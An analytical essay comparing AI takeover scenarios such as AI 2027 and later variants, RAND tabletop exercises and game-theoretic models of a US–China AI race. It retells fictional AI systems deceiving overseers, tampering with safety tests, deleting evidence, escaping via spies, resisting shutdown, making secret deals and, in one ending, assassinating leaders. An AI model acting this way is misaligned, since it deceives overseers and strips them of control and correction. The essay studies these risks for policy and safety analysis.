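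By December in AI 2027, the two countries' AI systems are about equally capable anyway. But OpenBrain now has five times as much computing power, and China expects it to pull far ahead. China wants both sides to slow down and is considering war if they don't. Diplomats discuss a complete pause, a joint project and an international regulator. Engineers on both sides have been working on ways to verify an agreement, but neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither is sure that inspections would catch cheating. They adopt none of the diplomats' proposals, and the United States tightens its export controls.

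DeepCent has heard about Agent-4 and suspects that its own model is misaligned in the same way. It can't slow down without falling further behind, so it looks for an alignment method that is quick and barely reduces performance. Hundreds of experts say they have one. The Chinese leadership gives in to wishful thinking and orders DeepCent to adopt a method that everyone present thinks will work. The method fails, and DeepCent's next model is thoroughly misaligned.

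China makes roughly the same mistake as the American committee in the other ending, but AI 2027 attributes China's mistake more directly to the race. DeepCent's leaders already suspect the danger, but they settle for a hasty answer because they are behind. The United States may even have made this worse by slowing down and then gathering most of the American computing power in one project, since China now expects to lose for good.

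By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 to DeepCent's 150, partly because of its computing power and partly because American cyberattacks slow Chinese research by 40 percent. When the president asks Safer-3 for advice, it describes three strategies: hold back and let China overtake the United States, race hard enough to crush China at the risk of nuclear war, or make a deal. The president chooses to race, a strategy named "We win, they lose."

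In April OpenBrain builds Safer-4, which is superintelligent. Opinions differ on whether it is aligned. The evidence looks good, but AI systems produced most of it, and if they are wrong nobody will find out until it's too late. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind.

OpenBrain again faces the choice it had in October, with doubts about a model and a rival close behind, and this time it chooses speed. Nothing terrible follows, because Safer-4 is aligned. The October slowdown gave researchers a few months to find better methods, but the committee still faces pressure to race and takes a similar, though smaller, risk.

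Rivalry also makes it harder for the Americans to warn China. In June they tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if China lets them examine the model. The Chinese suspect a trick. They agree to run American tests on their own computers, and these find nothing wrong, perhaps because DeepCent-2, which has been in charge of security there, has tampered with the tests.

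In July DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China. DeepCent-2 and Safer-4 agree to divide the resources of outer space, with the larger share going to the stronger American side. They hide this bargain inside a peace treaty, which they enforce by building a new AI and chips that can run only that AI. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. Around 2030, Chinese protesters overthrow their government in a bloodless coup that AI systems on both sides have planned, and a world government forms under American control.

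### What changes between the endings

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in October 2027 | 6–4 to continue | 6–4 to slow down |
| DeepCent's position at the vote | Two months behind | Two months behind |
| Next American model | Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 | Safer-1, weaker but readable |
| China's wish for a mutual slowdown | The president refuses | Diplomats fail to agree |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
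| Misaligned AI | On both sides | In China only |
| Treaty | 2029 | July 2028 |
| Who has the most power afterwards | Misaligned AI | A committee of American executives and officials |

The two endings compare two decisions that people might make in the same race. At the vote, the lead, the number of rivals and the enmity between them are identical, so the race is equally intense in both. The endings therefore can't be used to measure how much safer the world would be without a race. People often read them as a comparison between a world that races and one that doesn't, and the name "race ending" encourages this.

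The two endings suggest that a close race need not determine whether the leader slows down. In the 2013 model with public information, a given lead and a given enmity produce exactly one level of safety, but in AI 2027 they produce two opposite decisions. Kokotajlo and colleagues evidently think that a committee could slow down with a rival two months behind, if its members were frightened enough and the public angry enough.

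AI 2027 does not treat its two endings as equally likely, despite the matching votes. It says the race ending follows what seemed most plausible to its writers, while the slowdown ending follows what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. Because the slowdown ending assumes that humans keep control, it isn't evidence that they would.

A better test of racing would keep the committee the same and vary the size of the American lead. AI 2027 gives enough dates to try this roughly. Safer-2, the first American model that is both aligned and readable, arrives in January 2028 and is about as capable as Agent-4 was the previous October, so the detour sets OpenBrain back about three months. Its lead is only two months, which is why it falls level with DeepCent and the president turns to emergency powers. If China had remained six months behind, as it was in 2026, OpenBrain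 could have made the same detour and still been ahead. On these numbers, theft and espionage are a large part of why slowing down lost OpenBrain its lead.

A six-month lead would not necessarily have changed the vote. The committee might have taken it as a sign that the United States was winning, as the president later did with a three-month lead. The calculation shows what a longer lead would have allowed, but nothing in the story makes it clear that OpenBrain's leaders would have used it.

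Alignment research makes at least as much difference as the vote. In the race ending, quick fixes fail. In the slowdown ending, hundreds of researchers use Safer-1 to develop a training method that works within about a month, and the method then keeps working on models far more intelligent than they are. Several other combinations are possible:

| Closest rival | Decision about Agent-4 | Alignment work | Told in AI 2027? |
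|---|---|---|---|
| Two months behind | Continue | Quick fixes fail | Yes, as the race ending |
| Two months behind | Slow down | New method succeeds | Yes, as the slowdown ending |
| Two months behind | Slow down | New method fails | No |
| Two months behind | Continue | Quick fixes happen to work | No |
| None | Continue or slow down | Succeeds or fails | No |

If the new method had failed, OpenBrain would still have built a misaligned superintelligence in April 2028, since it was already refusing to wait. Slowing down would then have delayed the takeover by about four months. If the quick fixes had worked on Agent-4, the race might have ended much like the slowdown. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that most people they have spoken to at leading AI companies seem to expect something like this and don't think they will need to slow down.

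The last row matters most for the dispute about rivalry between states. Without a rival, OpenBrain would still have trained Agent-4 badly, and its leaders would still have had power to lose, but they would have had a much weaker case for refusing the safety team's request for more time. The scenario leaves open whether they would have agreed to wait, which depends on how companies and officials behave.

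The slowdown ending also depends on who wins. China's AI is misaligned in both endings, and people survive in this one because the American AI is both aligned and stronger. If China had ended up with five times as much computing power, its misaligned AI would have dictated terms. Slowing down helps here only because the United States then races to regain its lead.

### A forecast, not a plan

Kokotajlo and colleagues say repeatedly that they don't recommend either path. In an appendix, they acknowledge that the slowdown ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and relies on luck as well as hard work. But they think voting to slow down is better than voting to race. In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they say they are "emphatically" not presenting a recommendation as a prediction in the hope that it will come true. They released their own proposal in 2026,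 which would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Even when everything goes well in the slowdown ending, a small committee controls superintelligent AI and could use it to end democracy. Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Their description of the slowdown ending is slightly stronger than that in AI 2027, which calls it plausible that the committee would share its power with Congress and eventually the public. The danger comes partly from the race, because the government merged the American companies to stay ahead of China. Davidson and Hadshar had warned about this four months earlier and would probably regard the slowdown ending as a catastrophe narrowly avoided.

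### Doubts about the slowdown

Max Harms finds the race ending much more believable than the slowdown ending. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but expressing only his own views, he calls the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and says the slowdown contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

Some of those miracles are political. Harms doubts that American or Chinese leaders would take misalignment as seriously as they do in the scenario. They have spent their careers leading people, so they would probably conclude that the AI needed better supervision when it needed a different kind of mind. He also thinks the scenario overestimates people's ability to coordinate. If one country stopped and went back to a weaker model, the other would overtake it. If both paused, people who wanted to continue would take models to other countries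 and start new projects there. He thinks that only a worldwide moratorium would be likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

The slowdown ending partly matches his view. OpenBrain loses its lead after going back to a weaker model, and the two governments fail to agree on a pause. The ending differs by having the United States recover, which requires a fivefold advantage in computing power, help from rival companies and a successful sabotage campaign. A country without those advantages would have good reason to fear being overtaken.

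Another objection is that the committee's vote would come too late to matter. Harms expects a model as capable as Agent-4 to have read *AI 2027*, foreseen that a committee might shut it down, and escaped from its data centre or prepared some retaliation in advance. In the LessWrong discussion of the post *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one of the scenario's authors replies that escaping would be the riskier choice for Agent-4, because OpenBrain would react much more harshly to an attempted escape than to lies about research. The reply is convincing as long as Agent-4 expects to keep its position, but staying quiet looks much less safe once it knows that researchers have written a memo against it and that a committee is about to vote.

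Harms also worries about how OpenBrain arrives at a safe model. Researchers read the thoughts of one model after another and keep the training methods that give good results. Selecting for thoughts that look safe may produce models that are good at having safe-looking thoughts. OpenBrain tries to guard against this by not training the thoughts themselves to look nice, and Harms approves. But the researchers are still selecting for safe-looking thoughts, which weakens the main evidence that Safer-2 is aligned.

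Harms considers it very wrong that the scenario gives OpenBrain no close American competitor, and this objection has the widest consequences for the branch point. In April 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together, and he expected them to stay close because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results. He thought China might have caught up or even taken the lead by August 2027, because it would have centralised its research while the American companies still distrusted each other. The author who replied to him had already come to see the race as closer than the scenario assumes, but still thought it reasonable to expect one company to lead by a couple of months within a few years.

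If Harms is right, one committee's vote couldn't slow the United States down. Other American companies would have models like Agent-4 within weeks and would face the same temptation to use them. The government would have to restrain all of them at once, so the emergency powers that protect OpenBrain's lead in the slowdown ending would have to come before the decision to slow down. There would be several decisions like the committee's, and a misaligned model might need only one in its favor.

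Harms also doubts parts of the scenario's account of China. He thinks China's leaders are content to follow closely behind and would be reluctant to use up valuable spies on stealing a model as early as February 2027. He doesn't think this changes much, because American intelligence might notice China nationalising its laboratories and Washington might react in the same way. But the lead at the time of the vote could be quite different, which would change how much a three-month detour matters.

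These criticisms are one person's judgement, and Harms already expected an AI disaster at about the same time as the scenario does. Someone more optimistic about alignment would instead criticize the race ending and ask why the quick fixes had to fail. To get better evidence, Harms suggests that Kokotajlo compile statistics on how the tabletop exercises ended. The American companies compete separately in those exercises, unlike in the story, so the results could show how often players stop when a rival is close.

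## 2025 and 2026: scenarios with other rivals and other governments

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) changes two assumptions that Harms had criticised in the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027. OpenBrain now leads two other American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by only a month, and the misaligned Agent-4 resists when people turn against it.

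The new scenario keeps AI 2027's dates so that the two are easier to compare. But it also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and AI systems more persuasive. Because it makes five changes at once, readers can't tell from the ending how much difference the extra competitors make.

### Why the president stops Agent-4

The Chinese company DeepCent starts 2027 more than six months behind and narrows the gap by stealing OpenBrain's Agent-2. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on the security teams of all three American companies. None of the companies slows down, because any that did would lose to the other two.

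Competition also pushes the companies to sell powerful models early, because they need money to build data centres. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medication. The model removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph then discovers that the model knew about the danger and didn't tell anyone. After protests in several states, Congress requires the companies to hand over their best models for government testing and approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

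Officials are therefore better prepared when a memo about Agent-4's misalignment reaches the press in October. The president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, Elaris's best model, to test each other. Agent-4 has already removed the most incriminating evidence from its records, and it draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's. The results are ambiguous, but officials conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned.

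They know that shutting it down could lose the race to China, but they reason that neither country will win if the United States races ahead with a misaligned AI. The president orders OpenBrain to stop every copy. A close competitor probably makes this order easier to give, because the United States still has Elara-3.

In the 2013 race model with public information, a closer rival makes the leader less careful. The new scenario accepts that competition has this effect but gives it little weight, since OpenBrain spends only 3 percent of its computing power on alignment even in AI 2027. In the story, it matters more that early releases alert the public and the government to the danger, and that having more companies makes it more likely that at least one builds an aligned model. NeuroMorph more than doubles its spending on safety after the hospital deaths, and Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research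 to align Elara-3.

Both effects could easily fail. The author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group, and if Elara-3 had also been misaligned, the president would have replaced one hostile model with another. A reader commenting on the scenario thought people would soon forget four hospital deaths, and that it might take about 10,000 deaths to change public opinion as much as it changes in the story.

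### How Agent-4 uses distrust between states

Agent-4 starts planning its escape before the memo leaks. If it copied itself out of OpenBrain on its own, it would have little computing power, no excuse if someone noticed and no powerful allies. Chinese spies can solve all three problems. Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work, so it lets the spies' next theft succeed and hides the evidence.

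In China, Agent-4 starts working with Deep-1, the misaligned model that DeepCent built from the stolen Agent-2. When the Americans publish their test results, Chinese researchers ask Deep-1 to help interpret them. Deep-1 steers them towards the view that the US government shut Agent-4 down for refusing to serve American dominance. This appeals to Chinese leaders who already believe that the United States wants to dominate the world. DeepCent still freezes Agent-4 as a precaution, but by then Agent-4 has made Deep-1 far more capable, and it copies itself to computers in several other countries.

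The United States has now fallen behind China. The president uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which has already absorbed NeuroMorph. As in AI 2027's slowdown ending, the government responds with soft nationalization when the country loses its lead.

In November Agent-4 publishes itself online and writes to political leaders in dozens of countries. It admits that they have reason not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust the United States even less. It says the Americans are building a superintelligence that would let them rule everyone else. It also says that any government that runs Agent-4 can keep up with the Americans, monitor what Agent-4 does and switch it off at will.

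The United States threatens these governments with trade restrictions and makes them a generous counter-offer. It will share 15 percent of its AI computing power among countries that let American inspectors check their data centres for Agent-4. Its closest allies also get votes on some of the most important decisions about American AI. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, still refuse, because they would remain dependent on the United States. These countries first try Agent-4 on minor tasks, but many governments soon put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles.

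Most of these governments aren't in the race. They have no comparable AI system and little hope of building one, but they fear what the winner will do to them. The formal race models include only competitors, so they leave out the danger this fear creates. An agreement between the United States and China to stop racing might not remove that danger if other countries still expected the two to dominate them.

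In December Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over, and much of that depends on getting people to fight each other. When the United States retaliates with restraint, the two offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave Earth alone and take three quarters of outer space, while Elara-3 manages the rest for the United States and its allies. The White House accepts. Other governments hear only about an arms control treaty, which begins by shutting down about 90 percent of the world's computing power for AI.

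The peaceful ending is weak evidence that such a crisis would end well. The author thinks the deal could just as plausibly collapse into a world war and an attempted takeover, and chose the version where the deal holds largely because it was easier to work out. In comments published with the scenario, Kokotajlo calls the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic. He also concedes that AI 2027's slowdown ending was flawed because Agent-4 accepted its shutdown without resisting.

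### Secret state projects and private champions

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, vary the government's role much more widely. They tell five stories with two endings each, and only one of the ten is a clear AI takeover. It comes from a story in which private companies build the AI with government support, not from the one in which governments run the projects themselves.

Arms Race is the story with the most state control. The US president brings the three leading American laboratories together in government-owned data centres, and only about 200 people know. China finds out, merges its own companies into a state consortium and steals several American models. China catches up by June 2027 but later falls somewhat behind again. Both governments have sidelined safety, and neither has a plan for AI that rapidly improves itself.

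In July 2028 China proposes a pause in military AI, but the United States refuses because it has no way to verify one. A month later China moves against Taiwan. In one ending this leads to a largely automated war, and in the other to a nuclear standoff, after which both sides pause some of their military programmes.

In the story, the crisis over Taiwan comes before any AI takeover, so the story is not evidence that state control prevents one. Forecasts in the story suggest that the United States could have superhuman AI before 2029, and with safety sidelined, it might well have lost control of the AI.

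Arms Race also illustrates how the threat of sabotage can fail to slow a race. Barnett and Scher argue that such threats work only if each state can see what the other is building and disrupt it before it brings a decisive advantage. Security must keep terrorists from getting the models but still let rival states in. In Arms Race, both projects are secret at first, and a successful American cyberattack delays China by only a month.

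The takeover happens in the Take-off scenario. The American and Chinese governments give their leading companies subsidies, chips and classified data, and American officials join company boards. FrontierAI leads in the United States, and by late 2028 the Chinese company UnboundAI is about two months behind. Some of FrontierAI's safety researchers become suspicious because its models behave too perfectly, as if they had learned what their evaluators want. Executives dismiss the concern because the systems work and progress is fast. Researchers who keep asking questions get bad performance reviews or wait longer for security clearances. FrontierAI's nearest American competitor urges the government to slow development, but the government ignores it.

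FrontierAI first keeps Pantheon, its most powerful system, for internal use. The president asks the company to release it, mainly because he worries about how much power the company is gathering in private. The chief executive resists until Pantheon persuades him. UnboundAI responds with its own superintelligent models and publishes two of them for anyone to run, partly because it fears that American companies will otherwise control everything. Distrust between the government and its leading company therefore contributes to the first release, and rivalry between countries contributes to the second.

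By 2030 AI systems run whole organisations, and the people in charge mostly approve their recommendations. The story then splits into two endings, although nobody makes a decision at the branch point. In one, the AI systems broadly continue to look after people, although some also pursue their own goals. In the other, most of the systems were only pretending to be aligned. In 2032 they assassinate dozens of leaders, install compliant replacements, and build a joint successor that takes over the world.

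The race, the governments and the companies' choices are the same in both endings of Take-off. The endings differ in whether the AI systems turned out to be aligned, which nobody knew when they were released. In AI 2027, the model is misaligned in both endings, and a vote on whether to stop decides which one happens. Partly because the two scenarios vary different things, someone who read only Take-off might conclude that alignment matters most, while someone who read only AI 2027 might put more weight on the decision to stop.

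In a third story, Diplomacy, a rogue AI incident has already frightened both governments. An American company announces in 2029 that it can't make its newest model safe, and asks both governments to ban more capable ones, even for internal use. The two presidents agree to stop public releases but let internal development continue, since each fears falling behind and suspects the other of hiding projects. The compromise makes misuse by terrorists harder but does much less to prevent takeover, because people could lose control of a model that a company never released.

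The release ban may even slow alignment research, because outside researchers can no longer study the best models. In one ending, alignment falls behind, and in 2031 both governments start using powerful research models again to gain a scientific advantage. In the other, researchers find a way to detect deception, and dozens of countries agree on a licensing system.

The Centre for Future Generations, the European think tank that produced the stories, deliberately assigned them no likelihoods, so one takeover in ten endings doesn't mean a 10 percent chance of takeover. Its team started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and whether a method exists for aligning AI that is too advanced for people to check. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team discarded the combinations it considered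 inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten storylines.

Those judgements limit what the stories can test. For example, the team ruled out an arms race in which AI doesn't greatly speed up AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't care enough. Rival AI systems agree on a joint successor in both the stories and AI 2027, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Kokotajlo was one of the 20 experts who advised the team.

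### Losing control without a race between states

Barnett and Scher describe two ways a US National Project could end in misalignment. Alignment might be so hard that even careful people fail, or it might be easy but people fail because they rush. Only the second requires a race of any kind. Barnett and Scher lean towards the first, since they think alignment could take decades of research and expect superintelligence built soon to escape control by default.

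In Barnett and Scher's Light-Touch scenario, company executives or boards decide what to build, and competition between companies already leaves too little time to find problems. Barnett and Scher expect foreign states to steal the models and join the competition. Their argument doesn't depend on this, though, because companies that compete only with each other could also release a misaligned model.

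The clearest case without a race is the crisis exercise in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In the scenario, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption around the world. A week later, the US government learns that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. The agents are spreading through computer systems everywhere and have begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

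No race between states drives this plot, and no government project builds the agents. But the scenario starts after the agents have escaped, so it doesn't explain why anyone built or released them, and it ends before they have won or lost. It is more useful for studying how governments might respond to an attempted takeover than what causes one.

| Scenario | Rivals and lead | State's role | Who decides on deployment | Response to warnings | Outcome |
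|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, competing AIs | Two US companies 1 month behind; one Chinese company over 6 months behind until it steals models | Security partner, then joint manager after a forced merger | The president stops Agent-4; other governments choose to run it | The president accepts them; other leaders distrust the US more than the AI | AI systems and the US divide up space |
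| Özcan and colleagues, Arms Race | One Chinese state project, level in mid-2027 and then somewhat behind | Secret joint projects with companies | Governments and armed forces | Both governments put speed first | War or nuclear standoff |
| Özcan and colleagues, Take-off | One Chinese company about 2 months behind; US competitors further back | Supports private champions; officials on boards | Executives, at the president's request in the US | Executives dismiss them because the models work | Takeover in one ending |
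| Özcan and colleagues, Diplomacy | China close enough to overtake the US during a halt | Restricts releases but allows internal development | The two presidents | They accept the danger of release but fear falling behind | Licensing, or a return to competition |
| Barnett and Scher, US National Project | China behind, by a lead the US must protect | Directs or centralises development | The government | Haste makes problems harder to notice | High risk of losing control |
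| Barnett and Scher, Light-Touch | Several companies; foreign states may steal models | Mostly watches | Company leaders | Competition leaves little time to act on them | High risk of losing control |
| Smith and colleagues, Robot Insurgency | No race in the plot | Responds to the attack | Outside the plot | None before the attack | AI agents still spreading at the end |

In most of these scenarios, a theft or the fear of one changes the size of the lead, so a forecast that treats the American lead as fixed leaves out something most scenario writers consider likely. The warnings rarely contain proof. People act on them in the first scenario partly because of the hospital deaths, but ignore them in Take-off, where the models seem to be working perfectly.

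### What players did in tabletop exercises

Robot Insurgency is a RAND tabletop exercise in which players respond to an invented crisis as senior national security officials advising the president. RAND held four two-hour sessions over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 players in each. In the first of two rounds, players didn't know who was behind a cyberattack, and in the second they learned that it was AI. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four sessions, and analysts filled the rest.

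In every session the players tried to work out who was responsible for the attack, because the best response depended on the attacker. If it was China, they would consider the attack an act of war and want to deter or pre-empt further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they would want to work with China immediately to lock down computer networks. They didn't think the United States could do both at once.

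Rivalry between states could therefore make a takeover easier even if no race had caused it. Officials who wrongly blamed China would threaten the country whose help they needed most, and a misaligned AI would have good reason to encourage that mistake. The players found some measures that would help regardless of who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Many thought that current response capabilities were inadequate, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread so widely.

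The exercise doesn't show how often real officials would blame the wrong attacker, because every group learned who the attacker was in the second round. Nobody played the Chinese government or the AI, so neither could react to what the Americans did. The players also never had to choose between trusting a model they suspected and losing a lead, the most important decision in AI 2027.

Another RAND exercise is more relevant to racing. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits the idea of race intensity, but it doesn't establish that the belief made the players aggressive, since people who already favour a tough policy towards a rival may be quicker to believe that being first is decisive.

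Kokotajlo writes that sudden geopolitical upheaval followed by a grand treaty happens "quite often" in AI Futures Project's exercises, which is one reason he takes the 2026 scenario seriously. Harms had asked for statistics on how these games end, and "quite often" is too vague to replace them. People who agree to spend a day on a game about AI risk may also be more willing to sign a treaty than the officials they play.

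Smith and colleagues use their sessions to identify questions and missing capabilities, and won't judge which policies are best until they have run each scenario many more times. This is sensible because four sessions are too few to estimate how likely an outcome is, especially since the designers made small changes between them. A game can still reveal an option that its designers missed or information that every group asks for.

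Larger samples are possible, since RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports having run hundreds of such simulations. To test the effect of racing, organisers could give every group the same ambiguous evidence against a model, then tell half the groups that a rival is two months behind and the other half that there is no rival. If both halves kept using the model equally often, that would count against the view that rivalry stops people from heeding a warning. The players would still know that nothing real is at stake, so the result might not apply to real decisions.

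## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over whether states would keep racing

Leaders in these scenarios often keep using an AI they have reason to distrust because they fear that another country will overtake them. In 2025 and 2026, researchers argued over whether real governments would risk an AI takeover rather than fall behind, and whether doing so would serve their interests.

### The case for racing

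*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the case for racing from its defenders' own words. They argue that once AI does most AI research, the leader's systems will improve faster than anyone else's, so even a small lead will keep growing. The leader can then use its AI to develop cyberweapons, drone swarms and missile defences that make a rival's nuclear weapons useless, and finally force every other AI project to stop. If all this is right, a state that comes second will be permanently subordinate to the leader.

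Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, both want democracies to develop advanced AI first. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Defenders of racing consider it the best available option, though they generally don't predict victory with confidence. Aschenbrenner, for example, expects China to be a serious competitor.

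Opponents of a pause argue that a country can't safely stop alone. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a unilateral pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced more than $53 billion of investment and a plan to reach superintelligence.

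This is a reasonable objection to stopping alone, but it applies to a joint stop only if China would cheat. The case for racing also assumes the winner could control its superintelligence.

### How a race could defeat its purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind the case for racing, but argue that racing is self-defeating if they are true. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are well informed and care above all about their own survival.

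A race could lead to war before any state finished it. If the United States were about to build something that could disarm China, China would have as much reason to attack as the United States had to race. China might use only cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a racing state to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not have noticed that superintelligence matters, but then there is no race to win. It might keep its project secret, but its rivals could probably detect its construction and power use. Or its rivals might hold back because they expect to win, in which case the race is too close for anyone to spare time for safety.

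This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to build a long lead and use part of it for safety. A lead long enough to allow months of caution may also be long enough to provoke an attack. Espionage might make an attack less likely by letting China keep up, but the United States would then lose the time it wanted for safety.

Rendall and colleagues describe other ways a race could lead to war. Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two rivals might each believe they were ahead. One might enter a confrontation without knowing the other had already hacked its systems. But Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a state would attack to stop a rival's project, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and attacking a nuclear power is extremely dangerous.

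They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. If he is right, states would have less reason to attack, but also less reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage makes a state more likely to lose control of superintelligence and makes that loss more harmful, though they take no position on how likely it is. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the state that built it. To give that state a decisive advantage, the AI would have to improve too quickly for rivals to copy it or intervene, which would also leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control. Slower progress would be safer, but it would probably let other states keep up.

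This is a good argument for the direction of the effect, but it does little to establish the size. If the assumption of a decisive advantage raised the risk of losing control from 0.1 to 1 percent, a government that feared subjugation might still race. Katzke and Futerman add that even a controlled superintelligence could let a few people take over the winning country, so the United States might lose the democracy it had raced to protect.

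Rendall and colleagues also question whether the US government would use a lead in AI for safety. They write that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to achieve global AI dominance but has shown little concern for alignment.

### When holding back serves a state's interests

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is still rational. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, so it chooses to build because that carries the lower risk.

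Holding back becomes the better choice if an agreement reduces the chance that China builds superintelligence to 5 percent. It also becomes the better choice if the United States considers Chinese dominance only a third as bad as extinction and expects China to keep control of its superintelligence. In that case, holding back is as bad as about a 7 percent risk of extinction, while building carries a 10 percent risk.

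Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does too, but would rather race if the other races. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Many people instead think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does.

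Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and holding back alone at 0. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so it should hold back if *p* is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that an agreement could survive imperfect inspections. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3, the state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back. And if a government believed it could safely build superintelligence and dominate the world, it might value racing alone at 12. It would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, and the more it trusted its rival to hold back, the more attractive racing would become.

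*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when each situation applies. In its game, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, while one that pauses makes its AI completely safe. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*.

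In the 2013 race model, the bitterest enemies consider defeat and disaster equally bad. Here, disaster can be much worse than defeat, which gives even bitter enemies a reason to stop.

A state's chance of winning depends on its capability lead, Δ, and on uncertainty, *σ*. If both states make the same choice, the leader's odds of winning are exp(Δ/*σ*) to 1. A state that races alone multiplies its odds by exp(0.15/*σ*).

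If two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1 both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5, which raises its chance to 82 percent. That includes about a 69.5 percent chance of winning safely and a 12.3 percent chance of losing control, so racing is worth 0.695 − 0.123*C*. Pausing is better if *C* is above about 1.6. If the rival is already racing, the same method gives a threshold of about 8.9.

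| Cost of losing control, *C* | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

At a cost of 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 4, they are in a trust dilemma, so each will pause if it expects the other to. At 10, each would pause even if the other raced. A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier, and lowering *W* to 0.7 reduces the thresholds between these three cases to about 0.8 and 5.9.

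In the game, pausing alone can be the better choice, despite the warning about the large advantage it gives a rival. Suppose the United States leads by 0.2. It would win 88 percent of the time if both states raced, but only 62 percent if it paused and China raced. The United States is still better off pausing if *C* is above about 1.4, because racing would add too much risk of disaster. China has less to lose, so it keeps racing unless *C* is above about 3.6.

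These results depend on a generous definition of a pause, in which a state that pauses can still win the race and its AI is always safe. The game therefore assumes that delay solves the alignment problem, and a government that doubted this would have less reason to pause. The game also ends when one state builds superintelligence, which leaves out the risk that the loser might later build an unsafe one. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one state always builds it, so *σ* acts more like luck.

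They think the perceived harm from losing control is growing, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their evidence includes warnings from researchers, opinion polls, the new AI safety institutes and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The evidence shows growing concern, but most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and worried governments may still be unwilling to stop racing. Two of the seven researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban.

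### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter each other from racing by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. A state would gain little by racing if it expected sabotage to stop it from winning. Deterrence of this kind would require much less trust than a moratorium.

The proposal relies on the threat of the same kind of attack that Katzke and Futerman consider one of the main dangers of a race. That threat could prevent a war or start one, depending on whether each state knows in advance what would provoke an attack and believes its rival would carry one out.

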